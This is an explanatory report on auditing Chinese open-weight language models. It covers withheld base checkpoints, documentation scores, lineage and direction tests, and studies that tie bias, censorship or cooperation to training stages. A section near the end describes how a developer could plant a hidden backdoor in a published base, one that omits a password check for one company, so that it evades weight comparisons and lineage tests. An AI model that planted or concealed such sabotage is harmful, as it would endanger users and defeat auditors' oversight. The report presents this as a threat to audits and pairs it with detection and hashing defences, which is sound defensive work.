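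Developers discuss safety, but not as a reason for withholding base models. Zhipu delayed the finished GLM-5.3 because of its skill at finding security flaws, and DeepSeek's new release policy sets conditions for publishing capable models of any kind. That policy dates from December, three months after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash without a base, so it can't be taken as the reason. *腾讯混元发布Hy4大模型* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reported that Tencent, when it announced Hy4, promised a more responsible approach to open release with a focus on cyber and biological risks. Tencent then published the base as well. A developer can therefore have safety concerns and still publish a flagship base, although another company might weigh the same risks differently.

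Of the possible reasons for withholding base models, lack of demand is the best supported by data. In June 2026, Tencent's *Hy3 preview* collection on Hugging Face had about 90,000 downloads for the finished model and 305 for the base, or nearly 300 to 1. The ratio for DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about 260 to 1. Among models whose size is known, those above 100 billion parameters account for only about 1% of downloads, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. Small bases are far more popular. Qwen3.5-9B-Base had 430,000 downloads in a month. This would explain why Alibaba kept publishing small bases after it stopped publishing large ones.

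Low demand only partly explains why developers withhold flagship base models. Some users ask for the missing bases, and a single download by a university group can lead to results that thousands of people rely on. But if few people want a flagship base, a developer gains little by publishing it, and even a weak commercial or safety concern may be enough reason to withhold it.

Moonshot's likely reasons for releasing weights also favour releasing the finished model rather than the base. An analyst, Chan, told Scientific American that wide adoption can extend a company's influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. Other companies can serve the finished K3 immediately but would have to post-train a base model first, so publishing the base would add little to Moonshot's reach.

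### Developers outside China

The American developer OpenAI also withheld the base model of gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, and released only the finished version. An auditor of gpt-oss is therefore in much the same position as an auditor of Kimi K3. Brand and Lambert nonetheless describe gpt-oss as the most popular American open-weight model since Llama 3.1.

At the other extreme, Ai2 publishes Olmo 3 checkpoints from nearly every training stage, along with the training data and code. Olmo 3 is much smaller than the Chinese flagship models, and Ai2 is a non-profit that does not depend on selling access to its models, so it has fewer reasons to withhold anything.

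In *Answering in the User's Variety* (October 2026), Kou, Li and colleagues investigated the stage of post-training at which chat models learn to answer everyone in standard English. They wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and measured how far each model's replies took on the user's variety. A score of 0 means the replies to two versions of a request don't differ at all, and 1 means they differ as much as the versions do.

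For their main analysis, they used ten model lineages with every post-training stage public. None was Chinese: the ten came from Ai2's OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Tülu families and from a model called Zephyr. They could test Qwen, DeepSeek and MiMo models too, but compared only the base with the finished model. These are their scores for matching a user's British spelling:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished |
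|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.118 | – | – | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.124 | – | – | 0.061 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.220 | – | – | 0.070 |

In OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation (DPO) each caused about half of the fall, and reinforcement learning made almost no difference. The Qwen results show a similar overall fall but not which stage caused it. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, supervised fine-tuning caused the whole fall, because it was the only post-training stage. An auditor who knows how a developer trained a model can sometimes work out which stage caused a change even when a checkpoint is missing.

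The researchers' choice of topic partly explains the absence of Chinese lineages. MiMo-7B has a public SFT checkpoint, which would have let them separate fine-tuning from reinforcement learning. But they were mainly studying DPO, which is not among the stages Xiaomi describes for that model.

### What developers disclose about pre-training

Outside auditors depend on documentation to know how a model was trained, and DeepSeek's has also become thinner. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases or groups of related models, from 17 families, against 24 yes-or-no criteria. The criteria come from the Stanford-based Foundation Model Transparency Index and cover topics such as where the pre-training data came from, how the developer processed it and how much computing the training took. A model gets one point for each criterion that its official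 documents meet.

DeepSeek's scores declined over six entries:

| DeepSeek entry | Score out of 24 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 6 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 6 |
| V2 and V2-Lite | 6 |
| V3 | 5 |
| V3.2 | 4 |
| V4-Flash | 3 |

Qwen scored 5 for its first generation, 3 for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and 5 again for Qwen3. The audit does not cover Moonshot, Zhipu or Tencent. (Its "K2" is a model from a project called LLM360, not Kimi K2.)

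These scores are low but not unusual. The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.2, and Microsoft's Phi family also fell to 3. Olmo 3 scored 17. MAP-Neo, the Chinese model with a public training corpus, is in a group whose entries all scored at least 14. Across all families, scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between consecutive entries, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

A fall of one point between two DeepSeek models means little by itself. Islam and Zaman gave credit for information in an older report only if the newer documents stated that it still applied, so a developer could lose points by omitting that statement. An AI model made the first assessment, and the two researchers then checked it one after the other rather than independently. Three successive falls are harder to dismiss, especially as none of DeepSeek's scores rose.

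The audit scores only documentation, and a model's score doesn't indicate whether its base checkpoint is public. V4-Flash has DeepSeek's lowest score even though its base is public. Qwen3 scored higher than Qwen2.5, even though Alibaba first withheld its largest bases with Qwen3. An auditor of V4-Flash can therefore test whether a behaviour was present before post-training, but has very little information about the text that might have caused it. Qwen3-235B is slightly better documented, but it has no public base to test.

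## Whether a published base model is what its label says

Testing V4-Flash-Base shows how the model behaved before post-training only if the file is what DeepSeek says it is. A "base" label can mislead in two ways. The model may already have been trained on instructions, worked reasoning and conversations, which most people associate with post-training. Or the developer may have built the chat model from a different checkpoint, in which case post-training alone does not explain the differences between the published base model and the chat model.

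### Instruction data inside base models

Developers have a good reason to include instruction and reasoning data late in next-token training, since it prepares the model for post-training. Interconnects assumed in 2025 that every laboratory tunes its base models for its own post-training, regardless of what outsiders might want from them.

Qwen3.5-9B-Base was probably trained on some chat-formatted text. Alibaba says on the model card that it trained the control tokens, which mark where each turn of a conversation starts and ends, and a model normally learns a token by seeing it in text. Alibaba says it did this so that people could fine-tune the model in the official chat format without also retraining the embeddings, the stored numbers that represent each of its roughly 248,000 tokens. It does not disclose how much chat-formatted text it used or what the conversations were about.

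A user who wanted to do their own post-training asked on Qwen's discussion page whether the base model had already had any of eight kinds of training, including supervised fine-tuning, safety training, and mid-training on conversations, tool use or worked solutions. The user asked only for a high-level answer. As of 28 July 2026, nobody had replied.

By contrast, at least one base model from the previous generation, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produced gibberish when prompted in chat format, according to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026). An auditor who sends chat-formatted prompts to both generations could therefore mistake a difference in familiarity with the format for a difference in what the models know or are willing to do.

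Some developers do more than train a few markers. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose mid-training data consisted of public post-training and reasoning datasets, already formatted with the model's chat template. For coding agents, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 both had a mid-training stage of hundreds of billions of tokens, with long texts and agent material. It places this stage after the "base model", whereas many developers use that name for the checkpoint this stage produces.

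### What base models do before post-training

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested six base models in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They gave each model 500 questions from the MATH dataset with no template, so the prompt contained only the question. An AI judge decided whether the model had tried to answer or had just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often, and the researchers called it "a nearly pure base model".

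They also measured how much the prompt affected two of the Qwen bases. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples first | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Base models usually need worked examples or a template to answer well, but the Alibaba base models that Liu and colleagues tested did best without either. Alibaba had used question-and-answer data from chat models in pre-training, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the company joined each question to its answer as plain text. If so, the models had already been through something close to supervised fine-tuning.

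The last row matters for anyone who copies DeepSeek's experiment with a Qwen base. R1-Zero's template disrupts the 7B model's existing skill at mathematics, so the model starts with almost no measured ability. Much of its improvement during reinforcement learning comes from recovering that skill, though the model seems to be learning mathematics.

V3-Base was "nearly pure" only in the sense that it seldom answered a question given without a template. When the researchers used R1-Zero's template, V3-Base's output sometimes included self-questioning remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking." Such remarks were more frequent in R1-Zero's output. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened a behavior that V3-Base already had, although DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero had made the behavior famous as an "aha moment" that emerged during training.

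The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers counted self-reflection using an AI judge, with a keyword search to catch mistakes. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly such a judge can go wrong. On a sample of 60 sentences from Olmo 3, one judge greatly overcounted self-correction in the base model. Its labels showed self-correction falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during reinforcement learning, while human experts' labels for the same sentences showed a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%.

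### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues avoided the problem by counting a single word. Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, and the researchers traced it through 120 models and checkpoints, mostly on problems from the MATH-500 test. Here are some of the rates they found before any post-training:

| Checkpoint | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, after pre-training | 0.04 |
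| Olmo 3 7B, after mid-training | 4.03 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base | 1.96 |
| MiMo-7B-Base | 4.95 |

(The last Qwen figure also settles a gap in the release record, since the researchers could not have tested the 0.8B base if Alibaba had not published it.)

In Olmo 3, the word "wait" first appeared with mid-training, which included worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning alone rarely produced it. In 18 runs that started from base models that didn't use the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the resulting models wrote "wait" more than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

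All four Qwen3.5 base models that the researchers tested regularly write "wait", while the Qwen3 base models almost never do. Alibaba therefore probably added reasoning examples to the next-token training between the two generations, though perhaps not deliberately, because by then the web contained a good deal of text written by reasoning models.

Xiaomi's RL-only MiMo checkpoint writes "wait" 6.62 times per 1,000 tokens. Most of that habit was already in the base model, which fits with Xiaomi's use of answers from reasoning models late in pre-training. An auditor with only the RL-only checkpoint might attribute the habit to reinforcement learning.

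These comparisons are observational, since the models differ in many ways. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on Olmo 3 7B in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They had noticed that 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in its mid-training data began with "Okay". When they made the base model start its answer with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the RL-only version's 75%.

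To test whether the data caused this, the researchers ran a 10-billion-token version of mid-training twice from the same checkpoint, with the same settings and data order. In one run, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data. When made to begin its answers with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data solved 2.4% of the problems, while the model trained on the edited data solved 37.2%. Mid-training data can therefore determine how a base model behaves, including which word starts a chain of reasoning.

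### How mid-training passes for pre-training

Suppose a developer includes a million instructions and answers in mid-training, where some of the answers are polite refusals to discuss protests in China, and publishes the result as a base model. The model learns from these answers to refuse more requests about China than about other countries. The developer chose the answers, much as it would have done in supervised fine-tuning, but an auditor who tests the model could wrongly conclude that the tendency came from Chinese websites in the pre-training data. The auditor should say only that the behaviour "was visible in the published base", which is true whichever stage it came from.

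Checking for instruction data takes little time. The auditor can give the base model a few hundred bare questions and count how often it answers, try the chat template, and measure how often it writes "wait". The results can usefully be compared with those from an older base by the same developer, such as Qwen3 for Qwen3.5. These tests can detect conversations and reasoning in the training data, but they would not detect refusals that a developer could add as ordinary prose. ByteDance's second Seed-OSS base, trained without synthetic instructions, is a much better control than an older base, but few developers publish a model like it.

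The auditor should also vary the opening words, because a base model that never refuses after one opening may refuse often after another. Wang and colleagues found that different openings led models to refuse or comply with unsafe requests, in ways that matched different kinds of training documents.

### Testing for common descent

Even a base model trained without instruction data is a poor baseline if the chat model was not made from it. On Hugging Face, the developer or uploader fills in a model's parent, and nobody verifies the entry. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) notes that an entry can be wrong without bad intent, for instance because someone else re-uploaded the file. More often there is no entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which over 60% of models on the site had no documented parent.

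Auditors can test whether two models share an origin by comparing the weights of matching layers. One simple method is to measure how widely the attention weights in each layer are spread, then check whether the spread rises and falls in the same way through both models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the correlation between the two patterns is usually above 0.9 if one model comes from the other and between about 0.3 and 0.7 if they are unrelated. In the July 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, an anonymous group used this method and reported a correlation of 0.927 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving the model from Qwen.

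Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines this signal with three others. In their test, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, though a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3% would still be consistent with that result.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained independently, with a false-positive rate the auditor can choose in advance. The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the small components that make up each layer. Training does not favour any position in that order, so if two models started from separate random weights, unit 5 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 5 in the other than to resemble unit 500. But a fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's units in the same order.

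For each layer, the auditor takes the row of weights that belongs to each of the $h$ units. A computer then pairs every row in one model with a row in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. If row $i$ is paired with row $\pi(i)$, the test calculates

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}\left(\pi(i)-i\right)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if every unit matches the one in the same position and close to 0 if the pairing is random. A standard formula turns $r$ into a p-value, the probability of getting a match at least this good by chance. For unrelated models, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so

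$$P(p \le \alpha) = \alpha$$

The test is very sensitive because it combines the layers into one p-value. An auditor who declares two models related only when $p$ is below 0.001 will be wrong about one unrelated pair in a thousand.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same 7B architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. They also trained two models on the same data from different random initial weights, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated. Shared data therefore didn't cause a false alarm, which matters for developers who train many models on much the same text.

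The guarantee fails if someone shuffles the hidden units of one model, which can be done without changing its outputs. Zhu and colleagues have a second version of the test that can handle this. It matches the two models' units twice, using two sets of weights that must be shuffled in the same way to keep the outputs unchanged, and checks whether the matches agree. This version has no guaranteed error rate, but it behaved as if it had one on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

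*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes another score that such rewriting doesn't affect. In the paper's tests, the score also separated true descendants from models that had only learned from another model's outputs. This would help with a family like Qwen3, where a small model can behave like its teacher without sharing any of the teacher's weights.

If the architectures match, an auditor could use these tests to settle whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B shares an ancestor with the Qwen3.5 base. But most of the published evidence comes from dense models, so it would be wise to try the chosen test first on a mixture-of-experts pair with a known history, such as DeepSeek's V3-Base and V3.

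### Which checkpoint came first

A test for common descent gives the same answer if the auditor swaps the two models, so it can't show which one came first. The chat model may have been made from the base, or someone may have made the "base" by training the chat model on plain text, as one group did with Qwen3-32B.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, determine the direction with the help of a third checkpoint from the same family, which they call a witness. Treat each model's weights as a point in space. From point $A$, the auditor measures the angle between the direction to $B$ and the direction to the witness $W$:

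$$C(A; B, W) = \frac{\langle B-A,\; W-A\rangle}{\|B-A\|\,\|W-A\|}$$

The score is near 0 if the directions are unrelated and near 1 if they are almost the same. Two models fine-tuned from one parent usually move away from it in unrelated directions, so the score measured from the parent is low. The score measured from one of the children is higher, because the parent and the other child lie in roughly the same direction. It would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, if the two children had moved equally far from the parent at right angles to each other. The auditor therefore picks the model with the lower score as the parent.

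The researchers tested this on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, the method correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of cases, compared with about 77% for the best earlier method. On average, the score was 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child. Using every available witness raised accuracy to 99.4%.

Errors were most likely when the child had changed much less than the witness, or when the two had changed in similar ways. The accuracy figure depends on Hugging Face's unverified entries, which the researchers treated as correct.

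The same score could help with a question that DeepSeek has left open, namely whether it trained V4-Flash-0731 from the April preview or went back to V4-Flash-Base. The auditor would compare the two chat models and use the base as the witness. If each round of training changed the weights equally and in unrelated directions, the scores would be:

| Starting point of the July model | Score from the preview | Score from the July model |
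|---|---|---|
| April preview | 0 | 0.71 |
| V4-Flash-Base | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Real scores would be less clear-cut. DeepSeek probably used similar data in both rounds, which would make the changes point in similar directions, and the auditor would have to leave out the expert weights because of the four-bit rounding. Li and colleagues were also less successful at this kind of question. They correctly distinguished a parent and child from two children of the same parent about 82% of the time, averaged over both kinds of pair.

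None of these weight tests works on a hosted service such as Qwen3.8-Max. Ogawa and colleagues have a method for services that reveal the probability the model assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and the model's descendants inherit part of this increase, which the method uses to identify a model's parent. It identified the right parent 74% of the time, against 12% to 17% for guessing. However, it assumes that the auditor has every model in the family tree, and developers rarely publish them all.

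### What a pass proves

If a base and a chat model pass both kinds of test, the auditor can be fairly confident that they share an ancestor and that the base is the earlier of the two. But the base may not be the last checkpoint before post-training. For example, K2-Base would be a bad baseline for K2.5, because Moonshot trained K2.5 on some 15.7 trillion further tokens before post-training. The two might well still pass a test for common descent, because they come from the same K2 training run. Zhu and colleagues could still identify a descendant of Llama 2 after 750 billion more tokens of training, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

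GLM-4.5-Base raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it should look like an ancestor of GLM-4.5 whether Z.ai saved it before or after mid-training. The distance between the two models' weights offers a rough clue. StepFun's checkpoints show how far 750 billion tokens of mid-training moved one model, and how far post-training moved it afterwards. If GLM-4.5 is much further from its base than post-training alone would normally move it, Z.ai probably saved the base before at least some of the mid-training. The comparison can't be exact, because the distance also depends on the learning rate and the architecture.

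### When the baseline itself has been altered

A developer could also change a base model before publishing it. Suppose it finishes pre-training with weights $W$, then secretly fine-tunes the model to leave out a password check whenever it writes code for one particular company. Call this change $\delta$. The developer publishes the altered model as its base and also builds the chat model from it, which adds a further change $\Delta$:

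$$W_{\text{base}} = W + \delta$$

$$W_{\text{chat}} = W + \delta + \Delta$$

$$W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}} = \Delta$$

Both models contain the secret change, so it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one set of weights from the other. Testing the models' behaviour is even more misleading, because both models leave out the check, which suggests that the flaw was there from the start and perhaps came from careless code on the web. The lineage tests don't reveal the change either, because the chat model does come from the published base.

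If the developer altered only the base after making its chat models, the direction test might reveal the change, because the chat models would not have branched from the published base and the score measured from it would rise. But the edit would have to be large to be detected. Under the same simple assumptions as before, an edit as large as the changes from post-training would give a score of 0.5, while one a tenth as large would give only 0.01. That is below the average for genuine parents, so the test would not detect it. Li and colleagues say that their method has not been validated against deliberate tampering, and Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that their tool can withstand every attempt to evade it.

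No Chinese base model is known to have been deliberately mislabelled, and most developers have little reason to mislabel a base model when they can withhold it. The possibility matters most when an auditor suspects sabotage, because a developer willing to plant a hidden behaviour may also be willing to disguise where it came from.

A series of pre-training snapshots makes it harder to pass off an altered model as a base model. The developer would have to alter several snapshots convincingly or accept that the changed behaviour appears suddenly in the last one.

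### What a hash made during training would add

A developer could hash each checkpoint when saving it, sign the hash, and have an independent party record the date. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but when the developer later publishes a base model, anyone could check that the file matches the hash.

How much the hash proves depends on when the developer registered it. If that was before post-training began, the developer could not have altered the base afterwards to explain away something an auditor found in the chat model. A hash made only on the day of release proves much less. It identifies the file the auditor tested and would reveal a later replacement, but it would not reveal changes made before that day.

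A developer might also register several versions and publish whichever suits it best. It could rule this out by numbering the checkpoints and including each hash in the calculation of the next, so that none could be quietly dropped. The record should also state which checkpoint the developer used to start post-training. If true, that statement would remove the doubt about GLM-4.5-Base.

A hash can't show how the developer produced the weights. In the password example, the developer could make the secret change and then register the altered model with a valid signature. To rule that out, someone would have to repeat part of the training, as in the proof of training data that Choi and colleagues proposed. This takes far more compute than hashing.

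Developers could register hashes even for models they don't want to publish. If Alibaba had done this for Qwen3-32B-Base in April 2025, it could now show the file to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could confirm that the file had not changed since then.

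## How firmly a comparison can tie a behaviour to a training stage

Even when a chat model was trained from the published base, a difference between the two can come from the test as well as the training. Several research groups have shown how much this matters by closely comparing published stages.

### Cooperation in 21 checkpoints

*CoopShift* (Liu et al., October 2026) tested 21 checkpoints from seven lineages. Each lineage had a base model, an SFT checkpoint and an "aligned" checkpoint trained further with DPO or reinforcement learning. The lineages included InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, which starts from Qwen3-8B-Base.

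Copies of the same checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds in games where cooperating helps the group but can leave the individual worse off. In the public goods game, for example, each player keeps a point or puts it into a pool, which the game multiplies and divides equally among the players. The researchers ran two versions of every game, showing the models only the last two rounds in one and the last forty in the other.

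Averaged over six games, seeing the longer history reduced cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 in the SFT checkpoints and 10.9 in the aligned ones. Most of the increase in this effect therefore appeared between the base and SFT checkpoints. The statistical support is limited because the 21 checkpoints come from only seven lineages. The 95% interval for the increase from base to SFT runs from about 0.2 to 13.7 points, and the interval for the further increase after SFT includes zero.

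The lineages also disagree. These are the average contribution rates in the public goods game with the longer history:

| Lineage | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 98.8% | 35.7% | 3.8% |
| InternLM2-7B | 36.8% | 39.4% | 46.2% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 15.5% | 52.9% | 41.2% |

Contributions fell at each training stage in DeepSeekMath and rose at each stage in InternLM2. In this game, differences between lineages accounted for about 91% of the variation in the effect of supervised fine-tuning, and differences in payoffs for only 9%. An auditor who finds that fine-tuning made one lineage less cooperative therefore learns very little about its effect on another.

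Repeated runs of the same checkpoint can differ a lot. At one payoff setting, the Olmo 3 base contributed 20.3% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across five runs was 23.7 percentage points. An auditor who ran each checkpoint once could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the training stage.

The 98.8% rate for DeepSeekMath's base model is also suspicious because the model contributed about 99% of the time at every payoff level, even when it got back only 0.4 points for each point contributed. It may have been repeating one answer regardless of the payoffs, in which case part of the fall at the SFT stage came from learning to play the game at all. This can't explain all of the study's results, since the InternLM2 and Qwen3 base models did respond to the longer history.

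The choice of test can reverse the apparent effect of a training stage. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one player has to give something up so that everyone benefits. The aligned models volunteered 2.7 points more often than the SFT checkpoints when asked for a single decision, but 7.3 points less often in repeated play with the longer history.

### Political bias and censorship

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) is the most relevant comparison of Chinese base and chat models. It tested seven base and chat pairs, four of them Chinese, using models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each question described a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. The study also swapped the countries' roles, changed the order of the answers, and asked which country had acted less justifiably,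 so that a model that tends to choose the first answer would not appear biased towards a country.

They then read the probability that the model gave to each answer. The score for China is

$$\log P(\text{China}) - \log P(\text{other country})$$

averaged over disputes and opponents. Zero is neutral, and a positive score favours China.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | +2.91 |
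| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The Qwen chat model's score corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour, while the base model's is close to neutral. The chat model also favoured Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, over one called Bretherland, so remembered facts about China can't fully explain the result.

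The other Chinese models provide much weaker support for the paper's claim that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Baichuan's chat model is not clearly different from neutral. GLM's base model behaves so unlike the other base models that it may already have been trained on instruction data, the labelling problem discussed in the previous section. Yi shifted slightly away from China. Across all seven pairs, including three Western ones, the shift was toward the developer's own country or region in six. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight.

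Yi's result also shows how a small scoring choice can mislead. Its chat model often writes an opening bracket before the letter of its answer. When the researchers looked only for the letter as the first token, the model seemed to have moved 0.25 towards China, but when they supplied the bracket, it had moved 0.25 away from it.

Even Qwen's score depends on how the question is asked. When the chat model could explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were almost evenly split. A user who asks for reasons might therefore see little of the bias measured in the first test.

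Bladon and Bent measured bias rather than censorship, and deliberately left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Censorship tests usually cover those subjects, but the main tests have used finished models. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 had censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, which censored 13.4% of them. Both models start from V3-Base, but this difference does not by itself show that R1's own post-training added most of the censorship.

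That conclusion is unsafe because the researchers chose only prompts that R1 had censored, which fixed R1's rate at 100%. Suppose R1 and V3 each censored a fifth of a larger pool of questions, but mostly different ones. Keeping only the questions that R1 censored would make V3 look far more open, even though both censored the same share of the pool. A fair comparison needs questions that the auditor chose before seeing either model's answers, and it should include V3-Base.

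*InfoOps Bench* (2026) includes a useful control for such a test. A model that refuses to help with political propaganda may be avoiding either harm or politics in general. The benchmark therefore includes 50 factual claims critical of China and compares how often a model helps with them with how often it helps with harmless claims. For ten of the 19 chat models, the rate dropped by less than 10 points on the claims about China. Claude Opus 5 helped more often with the claims about China (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%). An auditor could give both sets of claims to V4-Flash and, in a suitable format, to V4-Flash-Base.

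Pre-training can matter as well. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies indicating that government control of the media already affects models' output through their training data. This is compatible with the Qwen result, because a model could learn an official account of an event from state media in pre-training, then learn in post-training when to repeat it. A test about invented border incidents would not detect the first step.

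### Comparing activations

An auditor can look for such a change in the models' activations, without relying on what the models write. In the study described in the first section, Haselhorst and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B's own base as its reference model. They trained the base to imitate the chat model, then measured the remaining difference on 518 topics, with ten prompts for each.

Politically sensitive Chinese content ranked first of the 518 topics for Qwen. On one of the study's two measures, the remaining difference was 5.0 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek-7B. The researchers note that the topic still ranked in DeepSeek's top 5%, but about 26 of the 518 topics will always be in the top 5%. Backdoors that researchers had planted in other models scored between 7 and 205.

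Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, reached a related result for Qwen2.5-7B by a different route. They subtracted the base's weights from the chat model's and extracted the directions in which the weights had changed most:

$$W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is the size of one component of the change, and $u_i$ is the direction in which that component pushes the layer's output. The researchers identified Chinese ideological content among the subjects of the text that aligned most strongly with the largest components.

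Outputs, activations and weights therefore all indicate that Alibaba's post-training changed how Qwen2.5-7B handles Chinese politics. The three studies measured different things, so they don't confirm the size of any one effect, but it would be surprising if the same error explained all three results. No other Chinese pair has such varied evidence. The model dates from 2024 and is far smaller than Alibaba's current flagship, so the finding is a reason to test newer models but doesn't show that post-training changed them in the same way.

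A method can also find nothing when comparing two checkpoints that certainly differ. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a technique that can reveal what a model learned from a narrow set of examples. The paper also applies it to the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B and two Llama models, where the results were no clearer than the baseline. Perhaps full post-training covers so many subjects that no single one stands out. The same result in an audit would not show that post-training had left the model unchanged.

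### What a thousand clean prompts rule out

Suppose an auditor gives a base model $n$ independent prompts and never sees the behaviour. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with it at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A thousand clean prompts still allow a rate as high as 0.3%, which would be 3,000 occurrences a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. Lowering the limit to 0.001% would take 300,000 clean prompts.

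Attributing a rare behaviour to a stage is harder still, because the auditor has to show that two rates differ. Suppose the behaviour occurs three times in 1,000 prompts with the chat model and never with the base model on the same prompts. If both models had the same rate, each occurrence would be equally likely to come from either, and there would be a one in eight chance that all three came from the chat model. The result is therefore weak evidence that post-training caused the behaviour. With five occurrences against none, the chance falls to one in 32.

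The prompts also have to be independent. An auditor might collect 1,000 answers by asking 50 questions 20 times each, but answers to the same question tend to agree. If $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the sample is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, the thousand answers are worth about 95, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

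None of these limits applies to kinds of prompts the auditor never tried. If a coding model leaves out a password check only when a particular company's name appears in the file, testing it on even a million files without that name won't reveal the problem. The auditor can reasonably extend a clean result to similar files, but can't use it to rule out an unknown trigger.

### Why absence from a base model is weak evidence

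A base model may have a disposition that a test misses because the model doesn't respond to the test as a chat model would. *ContractBench* (2026) is an extreme example, with 33 tasks that all require the model to call software tools. Every base model tested scored 0%, including Qwen bases from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper presents this as clear evidence that post-training produces the skill. But the base models did not produce valid tool calls, so the test could not show whether they would have done the rest of the task properly.

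Less extreme cases are easier to misread. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* found that chat prompts produced gibberish from the Qwen3-1.7B base model, so it switched that model to plain-text prompts beginning with an instruction to answer the question. On questions about the model's own nature, "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's answers and in fewer than 9% of the base model's, 9% being the level the study treated as noise. "Experience" rose from 15% in the base model to 35% in the chat model. Post-training probably encouraged this vocabulary, but the chat model also received a different prompt format, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

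Chat models can also have abilities that don't show in their ordinary replies. In a study of English varieties, Kou and colleagues found that after preference optimisation, OLMo-2-7B's ordinary replies contained features of African American English at 0.009 times the rate in authentic text. When a user explicitly asked for that variety, the figure was 0.567. Training had changed the model's default far more than its ability, so a test of ordinary replies would have wrongly suggested that the ability was gone.

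### How to draw a disposition out of a base model

The simplest remedy is a few-shot prompt, which puts several example questions and answers before the real question so that the base model has a pattern to continue. But the examples can introduce the behaviour that the auditor is looking for. If two of five examples are refusals, the base model may refuse because it is copying them, and if none are, it may answer everything for the same reason.

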